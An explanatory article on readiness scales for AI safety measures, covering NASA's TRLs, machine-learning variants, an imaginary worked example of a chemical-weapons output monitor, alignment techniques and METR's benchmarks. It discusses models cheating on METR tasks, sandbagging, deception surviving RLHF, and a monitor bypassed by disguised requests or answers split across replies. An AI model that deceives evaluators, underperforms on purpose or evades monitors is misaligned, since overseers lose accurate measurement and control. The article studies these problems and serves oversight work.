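# Readiness scales for AI safety techniques and their use as numbers

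## Readiness scales and the safety measures they rate

A readiness level is a numbered rank, with a written definition, for how far people have developed and tested a technique. The best-known readiness scale is the technology readiness level, or TRL, which NASA devised in the 1970s. It runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where a finished system has worked in real missions. Space agencies, defence ministries and research funders use the scale to judge which technologies are ready to build on.

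Developers of AI systems face a similar judgement about safety measures, which include tests, monitoring and technical limits. Some of these measures are in daily use, while others have only been proposed. A readiness scale gives everyone involved a common vocabulary for the difference. Because its levels are written as numerals, people may also be tempted to calculate with them, and whether the results mean anything depends on what kind of number a level is.

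### The nine levels

Stan Sadin of NASA drew up the first technology readiness scale in 1974, and NASA staff published it in 1989 with seven levels, the highest for a system validated in space. They wanted to settle a recurring disagreement between researchers and mission planners over when a technology had been proven (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015, *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*). A NASA white paper, *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), extended the scale to nine levels. The eighth is now for a finished system that has passed its tests, and the ninth is for one with a record in operation.

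The scale then spread through procurement. In 1999 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that immature technology made weapons programmes riskier and recommended wider use of TRLs. The Department of Defense endorsed them in 2001, according to its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023). US law ties a major programme's approval for full development to a certificate that its technology has worked in a "relevant environment", a phrase from the scale's middle levels. In 2014 the European Union adopted TRLs in its Horizon 2020 research programme, using them to help decide which projects were eligible for funding.

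| Level | Definition | Example from Mankins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Measuring how a new fibre's strength varies with temperature |
| 2 | Technology concept and/or application formulated | Proposing thin-film devices that would use a newly found superconductor |
| 3 | Analytical and experimental critical function and/or characteristic proof-of-concept | Reaching, in a laboratory, the temperature and pressure that a new propellant needs |
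| 4 | Component and/or breadboard validation in laboratory environment | Running new flight-control algorithms on a bench rig with simulated inputs |
| 5 | Component and/or breadboard validation in relevant environment | Testing a solar array made of a new material in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight |
| 6 | System/subsystem model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment (ground or space) | Flying a small working model of a new radiator on the Space Shuttle |
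| 7 | System prototype demonstration in a space environment | The Mars Pathfinder rover, as a trial for later small rovers |
| 8 | Actual system completed and "flight qualified" through test and demonstration (ground or space) | Loading a new control algorithm into the Hubble telescope's computer in orbit and testing it |
| 9 | Actual system "flight proven" through successful mission operations | Using a new artificial intelligence tool in live mission control |

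A breadboard is a set of parts wired together on a bench to show that a design can work. NASA explains that around levels 3 and 4, a technology has moved beyond paper studies and its components are in active development. At higher levels, the object under test is more complete and the test conditions are closer to real use.

The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* (2009), which the 2023 guidebook replaced, defines a relevant environment as one that simulates "both the most important and most stressing aspects" of operational use. Developers must either show that the technology works across the full range of intended uses, or show that it works for some important uses and extend the result to the rest by accepted analysis, so a few demonstrations under favourable conditions do not qualify.

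A level therefore applies to a technology in a particular use. The deskbook's example is a display that projects images onto the wearer's retina. Vehicle commanders and helicopter pilots had already tried it, but the deskbook rates it no higher than level 6 for infantry soldiers because they work in quite different conditions. For a related reason, an upgrade does not inherit the level of the existing system. Mankins notes that a new engine for a level 9 launch vehicle has to start again at a lower level.

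### Evaluations, monitors and containment measures

A safety component is one part of the arrangement that developers rely on to keep an AI system safe. Three kinds matter most here.

An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, testers might give a model a hundred hacking exercises before its release and count how many it completes.

A monitor is a person or program that watches an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags dangerous ones. For example, a company that lets an AI agent write and run code might have a second program read each command before it runs. If a command would delete files, the second program would hold it until an engineer had reviewed it.

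A containment measure is a technical limit on what an AI system can reach or change. For example, a company might run an AI agent on a computer with no network connection.

"Working" means something different for each of the three measures. The hacking test works if its score matches what the model could do in an attacker's hands, but even an accurate score prevents no harm unless somebody acts on it. The command monitor works if it catches dangerous commands without giving the engineer too many false alarms. The isolated computer works if the agent finds no way out. NASA wrote its definitions for hardware, and terms such as "flight qualified" have no obvious counterpart for any of these measures. However, the defence department has long had its own parallel definitions for software, and researchers have since reworded the levels for machine learning.

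### What kind of number a level is

People use numbers for several purposes, and arithmetic makes sense for only some of them. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales into four types, and textbooks still use his classification. A footrace provides an example of each type.

| Type of scale | In a footrace | Relabelling that loses nothing | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | The number on a runner's shirt | Any change that keeps the runners distinct | Counting cases, finding the most common value |
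| Ordinal | Finishing place | Any change that keeps the order | All of that, plus sorting, setting a cut-off and taking a median |
| Interval | The time of day at the finish line | *x* → *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | All of that, plus comparing differences and taking a mean |
| Ratio | Minutes taken to run the course | *x* → *ax*, with *a* > 0 | All of that, plus ratios and percentages |

Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal, meaning that the distance between two values has a size. The relabelling column gives a test for any calculation. A conclusion about the things on a scale is sound only if it stays true under every relabelling the scale allows. For example, if one duration is twice as long as another in minutes, it is also twice as long in seconds. But "twice" has no meaning for times of day, since four o'clock is not twice two o'clock.

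Averages fail the test on an ordinal scale, as the race shows. Suppose team A takes first and fourth place and team B takes second and third, so both have an average place of 2.5. If the four runners finished in 30, 39, 40 and 41 minutes, team A averaged 35.5 minutes and team B 39.5, so A was faster. If they finished in 30, 31, 32 and 50 minutes, team A averaged 40 and team B 31.5, so B was faster. The places are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which team had the faster average time.

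TRLs are places of this kind. Mankins attached a rough cost to each level, and the steps are far from equal. Reaching level 4 probably costs several times as much as reaching level 3, and reaching level 5 several times as much as reaching level 4. Cost typically peaks at level 8, and the last step, to level 9, costs less. These are one engineer's broad judgements about space hardware, but they are enough to show that moving up one level does not correspond to a fixed cost.

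With the race, an official could go back to the stopwatch and replace places with times. Readiness has no stopwatch. *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity* (2023), a preprint that adapts NASA's scale for people who license inventions from universities and federal laboratories, points out that there is no definition of a unit or quantity of readiness. The preprint nevertheless claims that a new level 0, for the stage of having an idea, gives the scale the quality of a ratio scale. This is a mistake. Ratios need a true zero and equal steps, and a new label at the bottom does nothing to make the step from 0 to 1 equal to the step from 5 to 6. (It is doubtful that having an idea counts as a true zero, either.)

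An ordinal scale is still useful. A laboratory can sort its safeguards by level, count how many have reached level 6, or refuse to rely on any below that level. The American rule for weapons programmes is a cut-off of this kind, and it requires no assumption about the distance between levels.

### Maturity, evidence, effectiveness and difficulty

Even when a level is used only as a rank, readers can easily mistake it for a measure of something else. If the command monitor described above had been in service for a year, it would be a mature piece of engineering, and a reviewer might well put it at level 9. That rating would not show how strong the evidence for the monitor is, how well it works or how hard it would be to improve.

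Every launch tests a rocket engine, but ordinary use tests a monitor only when the AI system attempts something dangerous. If the system attempted nothing dangerous all year, the monitor's clean record is very little evidence of what it would catch. Two monitors can therefore have the same readiness level even though one has faced thousands of staged attacks and the other has only gone a year without a dangerous attempt.

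Assessors also disagree about what counts as proof. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and found that words such as "demonstration" and "validation" in the definitions mean different things to different reviewers. At the aircraft maker Bombardier, one reviewer would ask for a physical test where another would accept a simulation. A manager at the farm machinery maker John Deere said that people who favour a technology tend to rate it higher than others do.

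The same literature contains only one measurement of this disagreement, from a small study. *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity* reports that 22 people were invited to rate ten technologies from short written summaries. Four did so, one only in part, and the researcher added a fifth set of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement between the raters was well below that minimum. When raters repeated the exercise at least two weeks later, their consistency with their own earlier answers was 0.531. Five raters are too few to support firm conclusions, and they used a modified scale. The interviews concerned hardware. Both results apply to AI safeguards only by analogy, though a newer field with fewer agreed tests seems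 unlikely to do better.

The scale accounts for effectiveness only by requiring a technology to meet a set standard. For level 6, the Department of Defense deskbook requires a technology to demonstrate "the required performance", so the level depends on the requirement chosen. A monitor built to catch 60 per cent of dangerous commands and one built to catch 99 per cent can both reach level 6, or level 9, by meeting their own specifications. A laboratory prototype at level 4 might outperform the 60 per cent monitor. Judging how much protection a safeguard gives therefore requires its catch rate and the conditions under which testers measured it.

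TRLs don't measure the difficulty of the remaining work. Mankins (1998), one of the scale's own custodians, argued in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty (R&D3)* that such a measure "is needed to complement" TRLs, and proposed a separate scale for it. Practitioners told Olechowski and colleagues that a level is a "snapshot" that doesn't show how much time, money or effort the next one will take. An engineering manager at BP described valves that were at level 3 only because nobody had tested them under the sea. Testing them in a pressure chamber would have raised them to level 5 with little effort. Other technologies stay at level 3 because nobody knows how to solve the remaining problem.

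Defence agencies have responded by adding scales. MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, lists five kinds of readiness for a new military technology in its *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026). One is the TRL, and the others cover whether industry can manufacture the technology, whether buyers have committed themselves, whether it meets a funded requirement and whether troops are willing and able to use it. The Department of Defense has also adopted a standard for human readiness levels, as it announced in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). More scales separate questions that a single number would blur, but none of MITRE's five gives a failure rate.

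### From ranks to risk

Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous AI system needs to know how likely its safeguards are to fail. A readiness level is a rank and doesn't include that probability. The probability would have to come from other evidence, such as how often past techniques at the same level later failed. This requires past cases that resemble the present one.

The other question is whether the levels of several components can be combined into a single figure for the whole system. Suppose an AI system has an evaluation at level 7, a monitor at level 5 and a containment measure at level 8. The mean is about 6.7, but it has the same problem as in the example of the two running teams. Engineers have proposed more elaborate formulas, including a system readiness index. A more basic problem is that a TRL assessment rates each component separately, while Olechowski and colleagues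 heard repeatedly that serious problems arise where components meet. A technology manager at BP with 18 years in the oil industry traced many of the big mistakes he had seen to poorly managed interfaces. A similar failure in an AI system would be a monitor that correctly flags a dangerous command but sends the alert to an inbox that nobody reads.

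## How a readiness level is assigned to an AI system or technique

An organisation assigns a readiness level by carrying out a technology readiness assessment. According to *Technology Readiness Level*, a short definition from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), assessors examine a programme's concepts, technology requirements and demonstrated capabilities. Engineers developed the procedure for hardware, but its steps also suit AI monitors, evaluations and training methods. The main difficulty with AI is that a test result may stop being informative when the model or its inputs change.

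### The steps of an assessment

Assessors first choose what to rate. In a large project, they usually rate only the critical technology elements, the new parts that the project cannot succeed without. Bakke and Haskins (2018), in *Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox*, explain that each element's level indicates the technical risk remaining in that element alone. Assessors need to define the element carefully when they rate an AI safeguard, because "the monitor" could mean only the model that scores each command, or it could include the threshold for raising an alarm and the engineer who answers it. A test of the model alone is not enough evidence to rate the larger element.

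Next, assessors define the intended use, because a readiness level applies only to a particular use. For a safeguard, they specify the AI system it will guard, the harm it should prevent, the people who might try to defeat it and the performance it must reach.

They then gather evidence, such as test reports and operating records. When a technology is too new to have much of this, they may turn to patents, published papers and expert opinion. In *Expert Elicitation in Technology Readiness Assessment*, Ristinen (2010) warned that an assessment by a single analyst is slow and open to bias. Ristinen instead sent experts a questionnaire with specific claims about each technology, then compared several statistical methods for combining their answers. The choice of method made little difference, but the cut-off for accepting that a technology had reached a level made a great difference.

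Assessors then match the evidence to the level definitions. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) sets out three useful rules for this step. Assessors should credit only what developers have done, not what they plan to do. If the evidence falls between two levels, they should choose the lower one. They should also not credit the maturity of a ready-made component, so a developer who builds a monitor from a widely used language model can't claim level 9 for the monitor.

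In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe a review process in which the panel grows as the project advances. The head of the research team decides alone at the lowest level, and fellow researchers join at the next. By level 8, the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. The panel either passes the technology or lists the tasks that remain.

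Finally, the team records the result. Lavin and colleagues use a "TRL card", which lists the owners, the reviewers and the versions of the code, model and data. It also lists modelling assumptions, known biases in the data and unusual cases that could cause problems. If someone later hears that a monitor is at level 6, they can check the card to see which version that level applies to.

### Levels for machine learning

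Lavin and colleagues, who include staff of NASA and several technology companies, reworked the scale because they thought machine learning teams rushed their products. In their view, a typical team takes a model someone else trained, adjusts it to its own data and releases it, skipping the work of levels 5 to 7. Their version has ten levels.

| Level | Name | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
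| 0 | First principles | A sound idea and a research plan |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on particular properties of the model |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Reproducible results in a testbed, with simulated or substitute data |
| 3 | System development | Well-designed prototype code with its own tests |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Useful results on real-world data for at least one application |
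| 5 | Capability | A working module that people outside the research team can run |
| 6 | Application development | Product-quality code that meets its specifications and the law |
| 7 | Integration | Passing tests of critical scenarios inside the existing production system |
| 8 | Flight-ready | The final form meeting every requirement, after trials such as running unseen alongside the live service |
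| 9 | Deployment | Live use, with checks for changes in the data and declining performance |

The level numbers don't match NASA's. NASA's level 4 is a laboratory test, whereas level 4 on this scale already requires real-world data. Vasquez and colleagues treat this scale's level 4 as equivalent to NASA's level 5. Bakke and Haskins suggest attaching the scale's name to every level to prevent this confusion.

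The largest change is that Lavin and colleagues expect technologies to move down the scale as well as up. They call a return to a lower level a switchback. In a "discovery" switchback, engineers find a technical gap while joining components together, and may send one component of a level 4 prototype back to level 2. In a "review" switchback, the panel sends a technology back, often from level 6 or 7 to level 4, and often for business reasons such as a shift in funding. Teams write "embedded" switchbacks into the process in advance. One of these, which matters a great deal for AI safeguards, requires a team that changes any component of a deployed system to take the change through level 7 or an earlier level again. Mankins made a similar point about putting a new engine on a proven rocket, but developers replace models far more often than engineers replace rocket engines.

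The process also gives a whole system the level of its least ready part. Teams have to calculate a risk figure for each requirement by multiplying the probability of failure, which they estimate separately, by an importance score from 1 to 10.

As evidence for the process, Lavin and colleagues describe projects in which they used it, including a tool that picks out brain tissue samples for a pathologist to inspect and a network of cameras that tracks meteors. They report substantial benefits but don't compare these projects with similar ones that didn't use the process. None of the projects was an AI safety measure.

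### Generality, use cases and automatic rating

Researchers working for the European Commission kept NASA's nine levels but plotted them against generality, meaning the range of tasks a technology can handle. Vasquez and colleagues report that only narrow applications reach the highest levels in these charts, which were published in 2020. A monitor that looks for commands deleting files from one company's database might be at level 8, while a monitor for any harmful action by any AI agent might be at level 3. A rating of level 8 for "AI monitoring" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the range of tasks. Vasquez and colleagues rate a technology at the scope its developers claim, and lower the level if the evidence covers only a narrower scope.

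Müller, Roth and Kreimeyer published an eleven-level scale in 2026 that starts from the use case. Before a team builds anything, it must define the problem, audit its data and check compliance with the rules. Vasquez and colleagues describe the scale as a response to projects that are technically mature but fail in operation. A safeguard could fail this way if it accurately detected something that nobody needed to stop.

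Vasquez and colleagues automated the rating with a program, RAIL, that reads a written description of a project and assigns one of nine levels. A language model first identifies the most realistic setting in which the technology has worked and proposes a level. Six instances of the model then each look for one kind of weakness, such as a vague goal, biased data or doubtful legal rights to the data. An instance that finds an explicit admission of a weakness must quote it, and can cap the level at 6 or 4. Ordinary program code takes the lowest of the proposed level and any caps. A final instance reviews the result and can lower it but not raise it.

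The test data were ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican research centre, mostly on robotics and computer vision. Gemini Pro summarised the experimental chapters, and Qwen3-32B, an open model that can run on a single graphics card, rated the theses. With the European Commission's definitions in a single prompt, the model rated nine of the ten theses higher than with NASA's definitions and placed six at level 7, including one whose real-world test consisted of reconstructing a single object with a camera. RAIL placed every thesis between levels 3 and 5. A single prompt containing RAIL's own rules gave the same level as RAIL for eight theses and one level higher for the other two. In one of those two, RAIL had found a sentence stating that the validation data were unbalanced.

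No experts had rated the theses, so nobody knows which of these ratings were correct, and Vasquez and colleagues make no claim about accuracy. The lower ratings are more plausible because a thesis seldom ends with a product in use, but a program that rated every thesis at level 4 would also look plausible. In 2025, Betancourt and colleagues compared a different program's ratings with those of experts. The program matched the experts' level for four of eight prototypes, was one level off for three, and was off by more for the last.

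RAIL is also a poor fit for safety work because it imposes a ceiling only when a weakness appears in the description, so a developer can avoid one by leaving the subject out. An assessor rating a safeguard should instead assume that any test missing from the description was not run.

### What counts as a relevant environment

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that TRLs miss what makes AI components unreliable. They discuss narrow military systems, such as programs that recognise targets. They write that mechanical systems usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, whereas an AI component can perform very well on inputs like its training data and fail on others. A program that recognises targets in clear weather may fail in fog. It could reach level 7 through a successful field trial and still be unfit for use. A component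 can also lose readiness after deployment, when developers retrain it or conditions change.

Their remedy is to add five gates to the usual levels. A system would have to meet a minimum standard for each of the following:

- alignment, meaning that it stays within its commanders' goals and the law
- justified confidence, meaning test results from a wide range of conditions
- governance, meaning oversight for as long as the system is in use
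- data readiness, meaning training and test data that represent the mission
- human readiness, meaning operators who understand the system and its limits

This argument relies on hypothetical cases, and Browne and Bailey acknowledge that somebody still has to define concrete indicators for governance. An earlier version of the framework included case studies. According to Vasquez and colleagues, some commercial systems at TRL 9 scored as low as level 1 on that version.

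The Department of Defense defines a relevant environment by its most important and most stressing conditions, so a defender of TRLs could argue that the assessors were at fault for accepting trials in clear weather. This argument works for fog, because engineers know about fog and can test in it. It is less convincing for a language model, since nobody can list in advance all the inputs that might make it fail. The department also lets developers use accepted analysis to extend a result from tested conditions to untested ones. Physics supports that kind of analysis for a solar panel, but no comparably reliable theory predicts how a language model will respond to a request unlike any that testers have tried.

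For a safeguard, the environment also includes the AI system being guarded. If a company updates its AI agent, an unchanged monitor will face different behaviour. A useful definition of the relevant environment would therefore name the version of the guarded system, the kinds of task and input covered, and the skill and effort of the people who tried to defeat the safeguard. The level would lapse when any of these changed. The safeguard could still fail on untested inputs, but readers would know how hard testers had looked for failures.

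### A worked example

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant for laboratory staff. An output monitor reads each draft answer and withholds any that would help somebody make a chemical weapon. The company requires the monitor to catch at least 90 per cent of such answers and to withhold no more than one harmless answer in a thousand. (The company and its figures are imaginary, and the levels are NASA's.)

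The assessor defines the element as the monitor's model, its threshold and the code that withholds answers. The intended use is to guard the current version of the assistant when customers write to it in English, including customers who try to bypass the monitor.

| Level | Evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | On a test server, the assembled monitor catches 485 of 500 harmful answers that staff wrote for the purpose (97 per cent). | Answers from the assistant itself, and attempts at evasion |
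| 5 | Hired testers use disguised requests to get 600 harmful answers from the assistant, and the monitor catches 576 (96 per cent). It withholds 60 of 100,000 harmless answers from past sessions. | A trial of the complete prototype in a realistic service |
| 6 | The prototype runs for two weeks in a full copy of the service. New testers, who know how the monitor works, get 400 harmful answers from the assistant, and the monitor catches 372 (93 per cent). When engineers crash the monitor, the service stops sending answers. | Operation with real customers |

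On Mankins's scale, moving from level 4 to level 5 mainly changes the environment, and moving from 5 to 6 replaces components with a working prototype. The monitor's catch rate falls at each step because the tests get harder. A reader who saw only these rates might conclude that the monitor was getting worse.

A month later, the company replaces the assistant with a more capable version that can spread an explanation over several replies. The monitor is unchanged and reads one answer at a time, but all the evidence for levels 5 and 6 came from the old assistant, so the assessor returns the monitor to level 4 on the day of the replacement. Testers then repeat their attacks, and the monitor catches only 210 of 300 harmful answers, or 70 per cent. It stays at level 4 while engineers redesign it to read whole conversations. If it had passed the repeated tests and a new prototype trial, it would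 have regained level 6 without a redesign.

### Agreement between assessors

Another assessor might have refused to give the monitor level 6, arguing that a copy of a service is a poor substitute for the real one. Bakke and Haskins describe a 2009 survey in which technology developers and managers received the same data and gave ratings that differed by three levels. They disagreed partly about the relevant environment. Developers tended to think that tests in real conditions cost too much, while managers thought that simulations were too unrealistic.

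Krippendorff's alpha puts a figure on such disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between ratings paired at random, regardless of item. For example, suppose two assessors rate four monitors. They both put one monitor at level 4 and two at level 6, but one puts the last at 4 and the other puts it at 6. The observed disagreement is 0.25 because they disagree on one monitor in four. Of the eight ratings, three are 4s and five are 6s, so two ratings drawn at random would differ with probability 15/28, or about 0.54. Alpha is therefore about 0.53. Although the assessors agreed on three of the four monitors, alpha is below the usual minimum of 0.667 because they would often have agreed by chance.

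When ratings cover more than two levels, some disagreements are worse than others. The ordinal version of alpha measures the gap between two levels by how many ratings lie between them, so it doesn't assume that the levels are evenly spaced.

The small pilot study in *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity* shows that alpha can be low. Its author, Malcolm Townes, first asked two people with long experience of licensing university inventions whether his level definitions were clear and useful. He wrote the summaries for his raters in the style universities use to advertise inventions, and altered some so that the set covered a range of maturity.

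Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was −0.054 in the first round, slightly worse than chance. One technology received levels 2, 3, 5, 5 and 9, and another received 1, 3, 5 and 8. The raters came within two levels of each other on only one technology out of ten. Alpha rose to 0.208 when raters repeated the exercise.

Townes suggests giving raters more instruction and merging the ten levels into five. Merging would remove some disagreements of a single level, but not a disagreement between a 1 and an 8. The raters may have disagreed partly because they worked from a short summary, which omits most of what a real assessor would see, and could not question the developers. Even so, anyone relying on a difference of one or two levels between AI safeguards should first check that independent assessors reproduce it.

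### Alignment techniques

Readiness levels can also describe alignment techniques, which aim to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. CeSIA's *AGI Safety*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, states that most of the solutions it discusses have "very low" TRLs. The chapter covers research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, research on how models work internally, containment, and monitoring. Its statement is a general judgement made without a formal assessment of each technique.

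Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, would rate much higher. In this method, developers train a model to produce answers like the ones people preferred. Developers have used it on leading models for years, so an assessor could reasonably put it at level 9 for making a chatbot helpful. CeSIA nevertheless calls it fragile. It argues that if a model learned to deceive during training, RLHF would not remove the deception, and it cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. RLHF would have a much lower level for removing deception from a highly capable model.

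*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, provides a way to describe this gap. It builds on an idea from Chris Olah of Anthropic and gives a scale of how hard the alignment problem might turn out to be. Each level is defined by what would be enough to align transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly.

| Difficulty | What would be enough |
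|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, with no special technique |
| 2 | RLHF |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, which adds feedback from an AI system to human feedback |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they could not check unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight improved by AI research assistants |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the model's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
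| 8 | A theory that predicts how models will behave before anyone builds them |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

A technique's readiness and the difficulty of the problem can vary independently. If the true difficulty is 5, RLHF is still a mature technique that developers can apply to every new model, but it is inadequate. Good test results would not reveal that inadequacy. The essay assumes that, above difficulty 3, a sufficiently aware model can earn perfect feedback by learning what its evaluators want to see, without acquiring the goals they intended. It adds that an inadequate technique may do harm by making a misaligned system look safe.

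The required technique may also change as models improve. The essay suggests that GPT-4 needed only techniques from level 2 or 3 and that a successor might need those from level 5. RLHF could therefore become inadequate without any change in its readiness, as the output monitor did when the company replaced its assistant.

The ranking is one writer's estimate, and the essay acknowledges that researchers disagree about which techniques prevent which failures. It describes the scale as ordinal, with especially large jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8. Nobody yet knows the true level. Two researchers can agree that RLHF is at level 9 and still disagree about whether it will be enough for the next generation of models.

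## Scales for safety evaluations

NASA's levels describe how completely engineers have built something and how realistically they have tested it. A safety evaluation can rate highly on both and still give wrong scores. For example, a test of hacking skill might run reliably in every major laboratory while mostly rewarding models that have memorised published solutions. A readiness scale for evaluations therefore has to rank them by how much people can trust their scores.

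### The Benchmark Readiness Level

*Benchmark Readiness Level*, a short forum post from around April 2025, sketches a scale of this kind. (A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a fixed scoring method.) Thomas Kwa, who wrote the post, is a researcher at METR, which measures what leading AI models can do. His scale ranks properties of AI systems, such as skill at hacking or a tendency to cheat, by how well researchers can measure them.

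| Level | What the level requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | A theoretical account of why the property matters for existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster |
| 2 | A working definition that fits both today's leading models and superintelligent ones |
| 3 | Observations of the behaviour in artificial settings, with first measurements that may have large flaws |
| 4 | A benchmark, though it may measure different core skills from the ideal one |
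| 5 | A benchmark that measures roughly the right thing, has a superhuman range and follows a documented, reproducible method |
| 6 | A "production quality" benchmark with high validity, a strongly superhuman range, every sub-skill covered and results for many leading models |
| 7 | Extensive checks of validity, and reasonable attempts to detect models that manipulate their scores |
| 8 | (left blank) |
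| 9 | Validity in the real world, and accurate results even for a superintelligence that may be deceptive |

Kwa placed "adversarial competence", which he classes as a risk of an AI system escaping control, at level 1. He put misaligned goals and how much AI speeds up AI research at level 2. He put cyber offence at level 4 because of CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, and software ability at level 5, with a benchmark he calls HCAST++, after METR's HCAST collection of software tasks.

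His example for level 7 is knowledge. Testers would measure it by combining MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, with fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. If a model has been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, a little training on correct answers should raise its score by much more than learning those few answers could.

The scale is a draft. Kwa wrote that the definitions "could look something like this" and ended by asking readers whether the idea was doomed. He doesn't appear to have published a later version.

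### One dimension or several

Kwa's levels cover four kinds of work. At levels 1 and 2, researchers define the property. By level 4, they have built a test. At levels 5 and 6, they show that the test measures what they intend it to. From level 7, they show that this remains true when a model tries to manipulate its score.

This order has some logic, since nobody can validate a test before it exists, and there is little point in protecting a test from manipulation if it measures the wrong thing. But the upper levels also combine qualities that can vary separately, including validity, range of difficulty, software quality and resistance to manipulation.

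A strict assessor would probably refuse level 6 to MMLU with fine-tuning, even though it may meet the level 7 requirement on manipulation. Level 6 requires a strongly superhuman range, but human experts wrote MMLU's questions and answers, and nobody can score above 100 per cent. A model far beyond those experts would therefore get about the same score as one that had only just overtaken them.

Vasquez and colleagues describe earlier frameworks that rate AI projects on several dimensions, such as how well the developers have specified the task and how good their data are. In one framework, the lowest rating becomes the overall level. The scales for different dimensions can have from five to nine levels, so a 5 on one may not match a 5 on another. For an evaluation, the separate ratings are more useful than an overall level, because developers can use them to decide whether to write harder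 tasks or look for cheating.

### METR's time-horizon suite

METR tracks how long a piece of work AI models can complete, using a suite of tasks that are mostly in software. It times skilled people on the tasks, or estimates the time where it has no timings, and then has each model attempt them. It fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, if h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of 1-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. As Kwa explains in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, the horizon is the amount of human labour that a model can replace at a 50 per cent success rate. It isn't how long a model can work alone, and models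 usually finish much faster than people.

METR has not rated this suite on Kwa's scale, so the levels suggested here are an outside judgement. For the models of early 2025, level 5 fits fairly well. METR publishes its method, analysis code and raw data alongside its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The best model of the time, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 1.5 hours, and the suite included much longer tasks. There were doubts about the suite's validity, which level 5 allows. The tasks are self-contained and well defined, unlike much real work, and Kwa reports that the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer. Whether the suite covers the "superhuman range" is more questionable, since skilled people can do the tasks.

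Level 4 is more accurate for the leading models of 2026. METR warns that values above 16 hours from its current suite are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, so a single task changes a model's success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. The estimates become less precise well below 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The top of the interval was about 4 times the bottom for the older model and 11 times for the newer one.

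Cheating was a bigger problem. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Neither way of scoring them measures the model's honest ability, because counting a cheated run as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show, and counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Kwa defines level 4 as a benchmark that may measure different core skills from the intended ones, and a result that depends this heavily on cheating fits that definition.

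The suite's level depends on its use, as the output monitor's did when the company replaced its assistant. The suite still gives useful results for a model with a horizon of 2 hours, so it remains at level 5 for measuring weaker models. It has dropped to level 4 for measuring the models that safety decisions depend on, because those models improved.

In about April 2025, in a comment collected in *All of Thomas Kwa's Comments + Replies*, Kwa estimated that if horizons kept doubling every 3.5 months, they would reach 16 hours in another 12 months and METR would be unable to measure them with HCAST. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

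METR tried to keep up by enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and increasing the number lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Opus 4.6, released the following month, still had a very wide interval. New tasks are also expensive, and Kwa puts the cost of timing people on the original ones at over $150,000. As of 6 October 2026, the last update logged on METR's tracker was from 8 May.

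A speaker in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from the research organisation Epoch AI, says that models reach the top of most benchmarks within months, and that very good benchmarks might last a year or two. Any level for an evaluation should therefore come with a date and the names of the models it covers.

Developers can also lower an evaluation's level without meaning to. In *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025), the pseudonymous writer shash42 pointed out that METR's data contained only 14 tasks in the 1-to-4-hour range, where that year's leading models fell. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company that trained its model on similar problems could raise the model's measured horizon, sometimes inadvertently. Kwa sees a more general difficulty because developers can train models on any task a computer can grade. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR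 would have to write more realistic tasks than the companies use in training, and he considers this hard.

The level would be even lower for someone who needs a model to succeed 99 per cent of the time. Kwa estimates that measuring a horizon at that reliability would take about 300 highly diverse, almost error-free tasks for each band of task lengths, which is more tasks than the whole suite has.

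### A review and a checklist

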